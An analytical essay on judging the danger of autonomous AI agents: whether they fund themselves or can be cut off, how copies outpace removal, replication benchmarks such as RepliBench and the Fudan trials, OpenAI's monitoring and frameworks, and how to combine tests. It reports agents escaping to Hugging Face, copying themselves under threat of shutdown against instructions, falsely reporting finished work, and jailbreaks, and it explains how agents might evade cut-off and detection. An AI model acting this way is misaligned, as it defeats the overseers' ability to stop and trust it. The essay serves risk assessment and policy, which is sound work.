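Whether such a worm is self-funding depends on what "the full cost of running it" includes. If it includes only what the worm pays, the cost is zero, and a worm with no income is self-funding. If it also includes the electricity that the computers' owners pay for, the worm isn't self-funding, so it passes the test. A defender of the test could instead count stolen computing as income. That gives a sensible answer here, but the same rule would count computing donated by a sponsor as income, making every subsidized agent self-funding. The defender could exclude computing that the provider knows about and could withdraw, but then the test would depend on whether somebody can take the computing away rather than on income.

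### Who can withhold what the agent needs

A simpler, more direct test is whether anyone who would want to stop the agent could do so by withholding money or computing power. This is possible only if someone controls a resource that the agent can't run without and can't quickly replace. That person must also want to stop the agent, or give way to someone who does, such as a court.

How quickly people can stop an agent depends on what they withhold. An agent with $50,000 in its own wallet and one rented server can run for 5.7 years if people can only refuse it money, but its host can shut it down within minutes.

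*Personality Self-Replicators* describes four ways of shutting down an agent that has got loose, three of which withhold something the agent needs. A host can close the server, unless the agent has hidden it or runs on a network with no single operator. A company that sells inference can refuse to serve the agent, but the agent may then switch to another company's model. Banks and card companies can block payments fairly easily, but an agent that uses cryptocurrency may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones. The fourth way is to exploit a security flaw in the agent's own software, which damages the agent directly and so might still work on one that can't be cut off from what it needs.

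Self-funding and cut-off often give different answers.

| Agent | Does it fund itself? | Can someone who wants to stop it cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Earner on one rented server | Yes | Yes, through the host |
| Spying agent on a state's own computers | No | No, because only the sponsor can |
| Family of copies that spreads faster than people remove it | Perhaps | Not while that continues |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that shutting down an earning agent's server can disable it "irrespective of its balance." A host that receives its rent on time has a reason to keep the agent as a customer, much as a sponsor has a reason to keep a useful agent. But a hosting company will usually obey a court order, and it has other customers to worry about. The agent becomes harder to cut off if it keeps a spare copy with a second host, even if its income stays the same.

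The spying agents need more careful treatment, because some agents with an unwilling sponsor can still be cut off. Anthropic could close the accounts of the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but if the group had run its own model on government machines, no victim or company could have withheld anything it needed. Other countries could refuse to sell the state more chips, but it could keep using the ones it had. The same sponsor would be paying in both cases, so a resource test based on who pays would treat them alike.

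### Copying against removal

When an agent has many copies, cutting off one leaves the others running. Whether people can stop them all depends on two rates: the number of new copies each copy starts per day, b, and the fraction of copies people remove per day, m. Each copy starts an average of b/m new copies before somebody removes it, so the number of copies grows when b/m is above 1. Epidemiologists call the same measure for infections the reproduction number, or R.

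Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in a matter of days. If it doubles every three days when nobody interferes, b is about 0.23 a day, and R is 0.23 times the average number of days a copy survives. The family shrinks if people remove copies in less than 4.3 days on average. OpenAI took about nine days to understand what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. If copies survived for nine days on average, R would be about 2.1, and the family would still double about every six days. Growing from one group of boxes to 133,000 groups takes 17 doublings, which is about 51 days if nobody removes copies and 98 days if people remove them after an average of nine days.

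Even if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before it is removed (R above 1), a small family may die out because the first few copies are all removed before they reproduce. If copying and removal happen at random, a family that starts with n copies dies out with probability (1/R)ⁿ. When R is 2.1, a family that starts with one copy has a 48 per cent chance of dying out, but one that starts with ten has a chance below 0.1 per cent. The same effort at removal is therefore far more effective in the first few days than later.

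Removing a malicious network after it is established may not eliminate it, as the malware network Emotet showed. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, while a family of agents would have to recover by itself.

Defenders can change both rates. Better security on household devices lowers b, and 华尔街见闻 cites a British law against weak default passwords. Faster detection raises m, and large models are easy to detect. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports security experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the covert spread of a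 current large model would also be easy to notice, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Even a model of a few billion parameters takes up several gigabytes, which is a lot of traffic for a television box that nobody is using.

An OpenClaw agent attracts no attention because it is only 50 kilobytes of text. But it has to buy or borrow access to somebody else's model, so the company running that model has a way to cut it off. An agent that carries its own model avoids this dependence but is easier to notice. The more capable small models become, the more easily an agent can carry its own model without attracting attention.

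Cutting off the money can still stop a family of agents whose copies rent their servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* distinguishes copies that each keep their own wallet from copies that share one with their developer, who can stop them all by emptying it. It expects arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers will want the profits. If so, the first self-funding families may be fairly easy to stop if the developer is willing. This method would not work on copies running on stolen servers, which would have no such wallet.

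Obtaining computing may not be the hardest part of replication for an agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models of an earlier generation on separate replication tasks. They did well at obtaining computing and worse at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the race between copying and removal because it includes both. In it, an automated process keeps shrinking the agent's services to reclaim their resources. Checking an agent's bank balance, or whether it can copy itself once, doesn't test copying and removal together.

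### A harmless program that nobody can cut off

Asking whether anyone can cut an agent off suits these cases better than asking whether it funds itself, but neither question is a test for danger. A small solar-powered satellite whose only program broadcasts the time would be harmless even if its radio receiver failed and nobody could send it commands. It would have no income or sponsor, and nobody could withhold sunlight from it, so it would do about as badly as a program can on a cut-off test.

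Adding an AI model need not change this. Suppose the satellite carries a language model that writes a new limerick every day and decides when to broadcast it. People still can't stop it, but it is still harmless because it can only transmit verse on one frequency. If it also had a working internet connection and could break into computers, there would be good reason to worry, even though its power supply would be the same.

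In the earlier formula for total harm, H = r × (d + c), c becomes very large when there is no cut-off. Total harm is still zero if the daily harm r is zero, however long the program runs, but if r is large, even a quick cut-off may come too late, as it would have in Anthropic's incidents.

There may eventually be many harmless programs of this sort. According to a comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, people will be happy to have most self-replicating agents around and to trade with them. If that is right, a rule that classed every agent without a cut-off as dangerous would misclassify many harmless ones. According to another comment, a family of replicators will fill its original niche and every neighbouring one, since each copy can start a slightly altered version of itself. Even if each copy were polite, a family that filled every free server on the internet would be a nuisance to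 everyone else who wanted one, so harmlessness has to be judged for the whole family as well as for each copy.

A cut-off is also worth having for an agent that seems harmless, because people may be wrong about it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent will start doing $1,000 of damage a day. The expected damage is $100 if its host can stop it within ten days, but $36,500 if nobody can stop it for ten years. A cut-off matters much more for an agent that rewrites its own methods, or whose owner can give it a stronger model, than for the broken satellite, which nobody can reprogram.

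## Capability tests and the cases they get wrong

The broken satellite and Spore.fun's agents are harmless mainly because they can do very little, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at breaking into computers. An agent's abilities explain these cases better than who pays for it, so the obvious remedy is to replace the resource test with a capability test.

A capability test gives an agent a task in a controlled setting and scores the result. It measures what the agent can do when somebody wants it to succeed, which may differ from what it usually does. Kinniment and colleagues took care to separate the two. When their agents refused to continue a test that involved phishing, the researchers replaced each refusal with a statement of willingness and let the agent go on. In one run they made ten such changes, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Removing refusals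 makes sense if the worry is that somebody will steal a model and train the refusals out of it. It also means that a well-behaved agent and a malicious one of equal skill get the same score.

### RepliBench

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench*, AISI's tests of autonomous replication. They worked out what an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, split each requirement into smaller ones, and arrived at 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains.

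| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining its own weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Copying itself onto new computers | Start copies across a network, each of which must then do the same |
| Obtaining money or computing | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service |
| Keeping access to those computers | Build a system for commanding a network of machines |

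Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. This measure is generous. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which exceeds one half once p passes 6.7 per cent. An agent that fails thirteen times out of fourteen therefore still meets the standard. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. An agent can safely retry a sign-up form ten times, but one failed attempt to steal its own weights may alert security staff.

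The models could rent computers and handle cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They did badly on the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The task was to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card, and some models tried to draw the card with simple graphics code.

AISI's *RepliBench* explains that if replication requires all four abilities, an agent's chance of replicating is no higher than its chance at the hardest of the four. An agent that gets money 2 per cent of the time will replicate at most 2 per cent of the time, however good it is at everything else. Failure at one ability is therefore evidence of safety, but success at each of them proves much less. An agent with a 90 per cent chance in each domain would get through all four about 66 per cent of the time if the results were independent, and only in a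 laboratory with simulated banks and cloud companies. Outside the laboratory, it would have to do everything in the right order without anyone noticing.

An agent that fails these tests may still be dangerous, for two reasons. First, the list of requirements may be wrong for some agents. An OpenClaw agent has no weights to steal, so failing the first domain would not hold it back. Black and colleagues also mention human help, and a single accomplice with a passport could get an agent past the identity check. Second, an agent can fail a task it is able to do. AISI saw models report that they had finished when they had done nothing, refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. The scores do not distinguish a model that skips a step on ethical grounds from one that cannot do it, and retraining may remove the model's reluctance.

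Later models did much better on the 11 of the 20 evaluations that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. They were still better at getting money and computing than at copying themselves and keeping access. GLM-5.2's spread across a test network and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that models have since improved at the last two as well.

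### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They connected each of 32 models, most with downloadable weights, to a program that let it type commands on a computer. They told the agent to replicate itself in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and gave it the login details. A trial succeeded if the model and the program that ran it were both working in the new container and answered a greeting. The copy also had to be able to survive without the original, so the researchers avoided models that run only on a company's servers. A copy of such an agent would stop when the company switched off the model.

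Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported that those models could do only a few of the tasks involved. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies' tests had probably failed to bring out what the models could do. Ten trials are also too few to show that the other systems cannot succeed, because a system that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail all ten about one time in twenty.

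Pan and colleagues treat self-replication as a red line that AI should not cross. Critics have objected that their experiment shows little about danger, because computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without threatening humanity. The agent's folder already held the scripts for starting the model, so the agent had to find and run them, which is a fairly ordinary programming job. Nobody was trying to stop it. The researchers had also set aside an Nvidia A800 for the new container, a data-centre processor that a household computer doesn't have.

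Most of this criticism is right, but the comparison with viruses overlooks the agents' ability to adapt. A virus repeats one method until somebody patches the flaw it depends on, whereas the Fudan agents made a vague plan and revised it when they ran into trouble. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, and the agents had to work out what was missing. In further trials, some coped with a restricted network or too little disk space. Anyone trying to remove a family of copies would worry more about this flexibility than about the copying. These trials couldn't show whether it would be enough against people who were trying to stop the agents.

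*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a test in which an automated process kept shrinking the agent's service. The agent had to set up a separate service that the process would not shrink, because the process also removed any new copies started inside the original one.

| Model | Started at least one copy | Set up a separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
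| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |

Mistral Small would get full marks on a test of copying but none on a test of surviving. Gemini 2.5 Flash started far more copies than it needed and still rarely escaped. These results suggest that an agent's ability to copy is a poor guide to its ability to survive. They don't show that the agents wanted to survive, since they had orders to keep the service running. All four models are also now old.

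### Lasting and doing harm

Calling an agent "capable" can mean that it is good at keeping itself running, which RepliBench measures, or at causing serious harm, which tests of hacking or of knowledge about dangerous viruses measure. The ability to do harm limits how much damage the agent can do per day, while the ability to keep running increases the time it takes to stop it. An agent with only one of these abilities may be a modest problem or a very large one, depending on which it has.

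A model can contribute to severe harm even if it cannot operate by itself for a day. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20 per cent would succeed with only the internet, odds of 1 to 4, then about 54 per cent would succeed with a model. A model used in this way needs no wallet, server or copies of its own, because the person does everything outside the conversation. The danger therefore depends little on how well the model scores on a replication test.

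An agent that can break into other people's servers can use them to do damage or to run copies of itself, so a single hacking test partly measures both abilities.

### Being able to earn and living on earnings

RepliBench treats obtaining resources as an ability like any other, which blurs the line between capability tests and resource tests. A capability test can show whether an agent could cover its own costs, while a resource test of the sort discussed so far shows whether it is covering them now. The two results often differ.

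| | Lives on its earnings | Has a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Can find new ways to earn | An automaton with a healthy surplus | A leading model doing office work |
| Cannot | The 1 per cent trading bot | ChaosGPT |

The self-funding test flags the trading bot and clears the leading model, which is backwards for someone who wants to know whether cutting off the money would work. That depends on what an agent could earn if it had to, which its past income may not show. Suppose a subsidized agent has never earned anything, costs $24 a day, and holds $240 when its sponsor stops paying. If it cannot earn, it stops after ten days. If it can immediately start earning $18 a day, it lasts 40 days, and at $24 a day it need not stop at all.

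That figure is hard to measure because simulated customers are easier to please than real ones. GPT-6 Astra did well on Vending-Bench, but its successor sold nothing in real businesses. Strangers on the internet may also be less generous or more gullible than the simulated people in RepliBench.

The ability to earn money is also ordinary. A model that writes good software could sell it, and one that translates well could work as a translator. A test based on this ability would class nearly all useful models as dangerous, including many that never act without a person's approval.

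### Where ability and danger part

People use GPT-6 Astra every day. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the company had begun to offer it to users. Most users presumably want help with code or correspondence. A pure capability test classifies all their agents the same way, regardless of what the agents are doing or who is checking them.

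OpenAI relies on supervision to make such a model usable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for its own research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. If this had worked as intended in July, OpenAI might have paused its agents within about an hour of the first alarm. The system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

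Supporters of capability tests can fairly reply that a high score is meant to prompt developers to add safeguards, not to condemn every use of a model, and OpenAI did add some. But the safeguards then depend on estimating the model's abilities correctly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped had no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

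Capability tests can also miss weak programs that are dangerous in large numbers. In 2016 the Mirai program took over hundreds of thousands of household cameras and routers, mostly by trying about sixty factory-set passwords. Its operators and their customers used the devices to flood servers with traffic, and one attack made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Mirai contained no AI model and relied on one simple technique. Testing a single infected camera would have revealed almost nothing about what hundreds of thousands of them could do together.

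AI agents could do something similar with fraud. If 10,000 mediocre agents each sent strangers 50 false invoices a day for $49, and one recipient in a thousand paid, the victims would lose $24,500 a day, or nearly $9 million a year. Each agent would take in only $2.45 a day. It would score poorly on a capability test for fraud, and if it cost a dollar an hour to run, it would fall far short of funding itself. The scheme would be profitable only on stolen or very cheap computing, where neither test would catch it before the invoices went out.

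A third difficulty is that the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code while programmers were using it for ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* summarizes an experiment in which agents managed a busy service. Some stopped copying themselves when computing power was short, but a threat of shutdown could make them start copying again, even when they had instructions not to. Some highly capable models never copied themselves excessively, while others of similar ability did.

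Safeguards vary just as much. AISI has found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its makers trained it to refuse, for every system it has tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. General ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, compared with about 48 per cent of the variation in success at replication in the Fudan trials. These figures come from different models and tests, so the comparison is loose. Still, if a developer reports only that its new model is more capable, outsiders learn a fair amount about whether it could copy itself but very little about how easily a criminal could misuse it.

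### How existing frameworks treat money and computing

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is a strict capability test because it rules out the ability even if the system never uses it. On a literal reading, the Fudan systems crossed this line only if a researcher's instruction doesn't count as approval and supplying the login details doesn't count as help. Another red line is that no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. This one concerns conduct, and it could cover an agent that accumulates money or computing power, but hardly one that only pays its server bill.

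OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines ARA, the ability to replicate and adapt without human help, as requiring a model to be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations." The model must also be able to commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, a condition that METR's older definition lacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Reaching $200 billion would take about twenty attacks on the scale of NotPetya. An agent that supported itself harmlessly with income from a blog would fall outside the definition, even if nobody could stop it. The definition covers agents that act on instructions as well as those that act on their own initiative, so an agent with a sponsor can still meet it.

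However, the 2025 framework puts ARA in a lesser class for further research, because OpenAI thought its account of how ARA would cause harm was not yet mature enough. The main class, which OpenAI must measure at each release, covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fit the hacking category far better than they fit ARA.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Union's safety rules for the most advanced models. Developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its situation allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. Affordances include access to tools and computing power and the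 degree of human oversight. Resources therefore count as something people give a model or withhold from it, and money the model earns has no special role. This approach works rather well for a model that is safe in one deployment and dangerous in another. It works less well for large numbers of weak bots because, as the European Commission explains, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

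In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with the European code and a Californian law. It divides loss of control into three tiers. An example of the highest is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures." The last three words make this a much better test than a bank balance. They exclude the trading bot, which would stop as soon as its exchange closed the account, and they include an agent that takes computing power without paying for it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, though, and repeats AISI's caution that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has.

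The same document counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. NotPetya would pass that threshold ten times over. The 10,000 false invoicers might not pass it, since their victims would lose $49 at a time in hundreds of separate frauds a day. The older framework handles such cases better because it lets illegal acts add up "collectively" to severe harm, but its threshold is so high that the invoicers would need more than 20,000 years to reach it.

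OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to take more account of the environments models operate in. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, already assigns different safeguards to different settings. OpenAI confines models to sealed environments during research. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for outside customers it adds protection against misuse. A model can therefore come under different rules without any change in its abilities or income.

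## Ways of combining a resource test with a capability test

A capability test misses the agents that send false invoices, because each is weak on its own, and it flags every office worker's agent that runs on a leading model. A self-funding test makes different mistakes. It flags the harmless trading bot and clears the spies' dangerous agents. Doctors often combine two imperfect tests, for instance by following a blood test with a scan. In medicine and with AI agents, whether this helps depends on how the results are combined.

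### Four rules

The simplest ways to join the two tests are these:

- "Both" flags an agent only if it funds itself and is highly capable.
- "Either" flags an agent if it funds itself or is highly capable.
- "Gate" flags an agent if it is highly capable, and its funding then decides which duties follow.
- "Score" gives an agent points for capability and for funding itself, and flags it if the total is high enough.

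The definition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* is a "both" rule, so an agent with a fixed sponsor does not meet it, however capable or harmful the agent is. It would therefore be a poor definition of a dangerous agent, though it is a sensible way to define a new kind of agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is closer to a gate. It sorts a bank's agents into five tiers by how autonomously they act, then adds six descriptions, such as whether the agent's actions are reversible and who backs the model and its infrastructure. The tiers measure autonomy rather than ability, but the order is the same: the system's own features come first and its backer second.

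Under a gate, the sponsor of a capable agent could be required to monitor it and be able to pause it quickly. A capable agent that funds itself needs a different arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for registering agents in tiers, much as companies register. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its degree of autonomy, the data it may use and the person responsible for deploying it, and offers that person some legal protection as an incentive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that a self-funding agent could be required to carry insurance or post a bond, while anyone who helped deploy it or profited from it would remain liable.

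An agent that costs $24 a day to run and earns $30 would need about four and a half years to save for a $10,000 bond. In most cases a person would have to put up the money, and would then have a reason to watch what the agent did.

### How the main cases come out

In the table below, each agent gets 0 to 3 points for capability and 0 to 3 for funding, based on rough judgement. Software that follows one fixed rule gets 0 for capability, and an agent that can break into well-protected systems gets 3. An agent whose sponsor pays nearly everything gets 0 for funding, and one that covers all its costs gets 3. The capability test flags agents with at least 2 points for capability, the self-funding test flags those with 3 for funding, and the combined score flags those with a total of at least 4.

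| Agent | Dangerous? | Capability + funding | Both | Either | Gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 per cent trading bot | No | 0 + 3 | Correct | False positive | Correct | Correct |
| First Spore.fun agent | No | 1 + 3 | Correct | False positive | Correct | False positive |
| ChaosGPT | No | 1 + 0 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Office agent on a leading model | No | 3 + 0 | Correct | False positive | False positive | Correct |
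| Spies' agents of 2025 | Yes | 3 + 0 | False negative | Correct | Correct | False negative |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | 3 + 0 | False negative | Correct | Correct | False negative |
| Thief's agents living on stolen card data | Yes | 2 + 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10,000 false invoicers | Yes, together | 1 + 0 | False negative | False negative | False negative | False negative |

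The gate makes two errors, "both" makes three, and "either" and the score make four each. These counts depend on which cases the table includes. Millions of people use agents like the one in the office, and each of these agents would add a false positive to the gate's total. But a flag under the gate leads to extra duties rather than a ban, so each of these errors does fairly little harm.

The score does badly because a lack of income can offset an ability to break into servers. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the spies' agents but also flag the trading bot, since both score 3. Doubling the points for capability and setting the threshold at 6 would separate them, and the score would then match the gate's result in every row.

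*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust summed scores. Its proposed system audits an agent on three things: whether it keeps to its constraints, whether it resists made-up claims, and whether it changes course when an ethical problem comes up. The lowest result determines how much money the agent may handle, so an agent rated 3, 3 and 0 counts as a 0, even though its average is 2. Baxi also reports that ordinary capability scores had almost no correlation with these results. If that holds more widely, a capability test can identify the agents that need attention but not the ones that will behave well.

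### A worked example

We can't estimate how often a rule goes wrong from eight hand-picked cases. To do that, we need a test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous agents it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless agents it clears. Nobody has measured either rate for AI agents, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose there are 10,000 agents, of which 100 are dangerous. The resource test flags 30 per cent of the dangerous agents and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The capability test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous agents and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group, so being flagged by one does not change an agent's chance of being flagged by the other.

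Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, set out the formulas for combining two tests. For "both", the rates multiply:

sensitivity = 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

false alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

For "either", an agent escapes only if both tests clear it:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.93

false alarm rate = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

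| Rule | Dangerous agents caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Specificity | Share of flagged agents that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource test alone | 30 | 990 | 90% | 3% |
| Capability test alone, or gate | 90 | 495 | 95% | 15% |
| Both | 27 | 50 | 99.5% | 35% |
| Either | 93 | 1,436 | 85.5% | 6% |

The gate flags exactly the same agents as the capability test, because funding is considered only after that test has flagged an agent. Even with the capability test, most flagged agents are harmless, because harmless agents outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

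The choice between the rules depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose investigating a false alarm costs $1,000. Moving from the capability test to "either" catches three more dangerous agents but adds about 941 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous agent costs more than about $314,000. Moving from the capability test to "both" saves about 446 investigations but misses 63 more dangerous agents, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about $7,000. Between those figures, the capability test alone is cheapest.

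Some dangerous agents can easily do more than $314,000 of damage, which is an argument for "either". But the three extra agents it catches may well be less harmful than average, because they scored below the capability test's threshold. A regulator who wanted to catch them could also lower that threshold, which might produce fewer false alarms than flagging every bot that funds itself.

The table omits the score because, when each test gives only a yes or a no, a score is equivalent to one of the other rules. If each flag is worth one point, requiring two points is "both" and requiring one is "either". If a capability flag is worth three points and a self-funding flag one, a threshold of three gives the capability test alone. Böttcher and colleagues note that when two tests each do better than chance, only "both", "either" and one of the single tests are efficient, meaning that no other rule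 beats them in one respect without doing worse in the other. Here that single test is the capability test. A score can do better when results are graded, because it can distinguish an excellent hacker from a passable one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses a risk score to combine graded medical tests.

### What the resource test adds

The resource test in this example is much weaker than the capability test, but it is still informative. It flags 30 per cent of dangerous agents and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so a dangerous agent is three times as likely to be flagged, which gives a resource flag a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds that an agent is dangerous start at 1 to 99, and a resource flag raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent. A capability flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the two tests' errors are independent, both flags together multiply the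 starting odds by 54, which raises the probability to 35 per cent.

That information could help inspectors who don't have time to examine all 585 agents that the capability test flags. If they could examine only 100, they would find about 15 dangerous agents by picking at random, but about 30 by starting with those that also funded themselves.

The resource test would carry no information if it flagged dangerous and harmless agents equally often. If 10 per cent of each group funded themselves, the chance that a self-funding agent was dangerous would be 1 per cent, the same as for any other agent.

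The resource test can also become useless because its results are probably not independent of the capability test's. Capable agents, including harmless ones, are more likely both to earn a living and to be flagged by the capability test. Suppose 32.4 per cent of the agents that the capability test flags fund themselves, against 8.8 per cent of those it clears, and that within each group dangerous and harmless agents are equally likely to do so. The resource test would still flag 30 per cent of all dangerous agents and 10 per cent of all harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio would still be three. But inspectors who already knew the capability result would learn nothing more about danger from the funding result.

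| Rule | If errors are independent | If earning depends only on the capability result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 caught, 50 false alarms | 29 caught, 160 false alarms |
| Either | 93 caught, 1,436 false alarms | 91 caught, 1,325 false alarms |
| 100 inspections, self-funders first | About 30 dangerous agents found | About 15 dangerous agents found |

With the second set of numbers, 15 per cent of the agents flagged by both tests are dangerous, the same share as for the capability test alone. Requiring both flags would then be no better than randomly picking a third of the agents flagged by the capability test.

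Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in medicine in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. When two tests tend to agree about patients who have a disease, requiring both to be positive catches more of those patients than it would if the tests were independent, and accepting either positive catches fewer. When the tests also tend to agree about healthy people, requiring both gives more false alarms and accepting either gives fewer. Such agreement is common. In data on nine antibody tests, Böttcher and colleagues found that a positive result on one test made a positive result on another about 40 per cent more likely on average, even among people who had all had COVID-19.

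If we assume nothing about how the two tests' errors are related, "both" could catch from 20 to 30 dangerous agents in the example and raise from 0 to 495 false alarms. A regulator therefore can't work out how well a combined rule performs from separate studies of the two tests, and needs results from running both tests on the same agents.

Money may matter even among equally capable agents. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had agents choose among memes, and every model tested picked harmful ones substantially more often when the experimenters presented its economic situation as a matter of survival. The most carefully trained models acknowledged the harm when the pressure was low, but under pressure they tended to leave it out of their written reasoning. If self-funding agents face this kind of pressure more often, a self-funding flag adds information to a capability flag. But a sponsor can put a subsidized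 agent under the same pressure, so a test for survival pressure might be more informative than a test for income.

### The American rules on dangerous pathogens

The US government has faced a similar choice over research on pathogens, where the two properties are transmissibility (how easily a pathogen spreads) and virulence (how ill it makes people).

Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), a potential pandemic pathogen had to be both likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. A proposal expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind needed a special review before HHS would fund it. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

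Requiring both conditions makes sense for pandemics because spread multiplies the harm. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that the H5N1 bird flu killed about 60 per cent of the people who caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely passed from person to person. If each patient infected 0.1 other people on average, one infection caught from a bird would lead to about 1.1 cases in all and 0.7 deaths. A virus that killed only 1.1 per cent of patients, one estimate for COVID-19 in the United States, would kill 1.1 million people if it infected 100 million.

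Pathogens that are deadly but spread poorly can still be used as weapons, and American law deals with them separately. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold certain organisms and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax, which hardly ever passes between people. In 2023, the program had 226 registered organizations and 8,599 registered people. A rule covering only pathogens that are both deadly and easily spread therefore didn't have to catch everything, because this program covered much of what it missed. A government that flagged only capable, self-funding agents would need a similar second rule for capable agents that don't fund themselves, such as those run by spies.

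Later revisions relaxed the requirement that a pathogen be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023), a copy of a report by the government's biosecurity advisers, found the definitions too narrow because they put too much weight on pathogens with both properties. A 2024 policy lowered the virulence requirement to "moderate to severe disease". It was due to take effect in May 2025, but the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced it and the 2017 guidance behind the health department's framework.

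The new policy bans federal money for research that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The ban applies only if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society, which keeps it from covering every trivial experiment. The policy is therefore an "either" rule with seven parts and a further condition. The 2017 framework had listed the same seven outcomes as reasons for reviewers to take extra care. The new policy leaves the Select Agent rules in force.

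A wider rule produces more false positives. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency worked out its own requirements.

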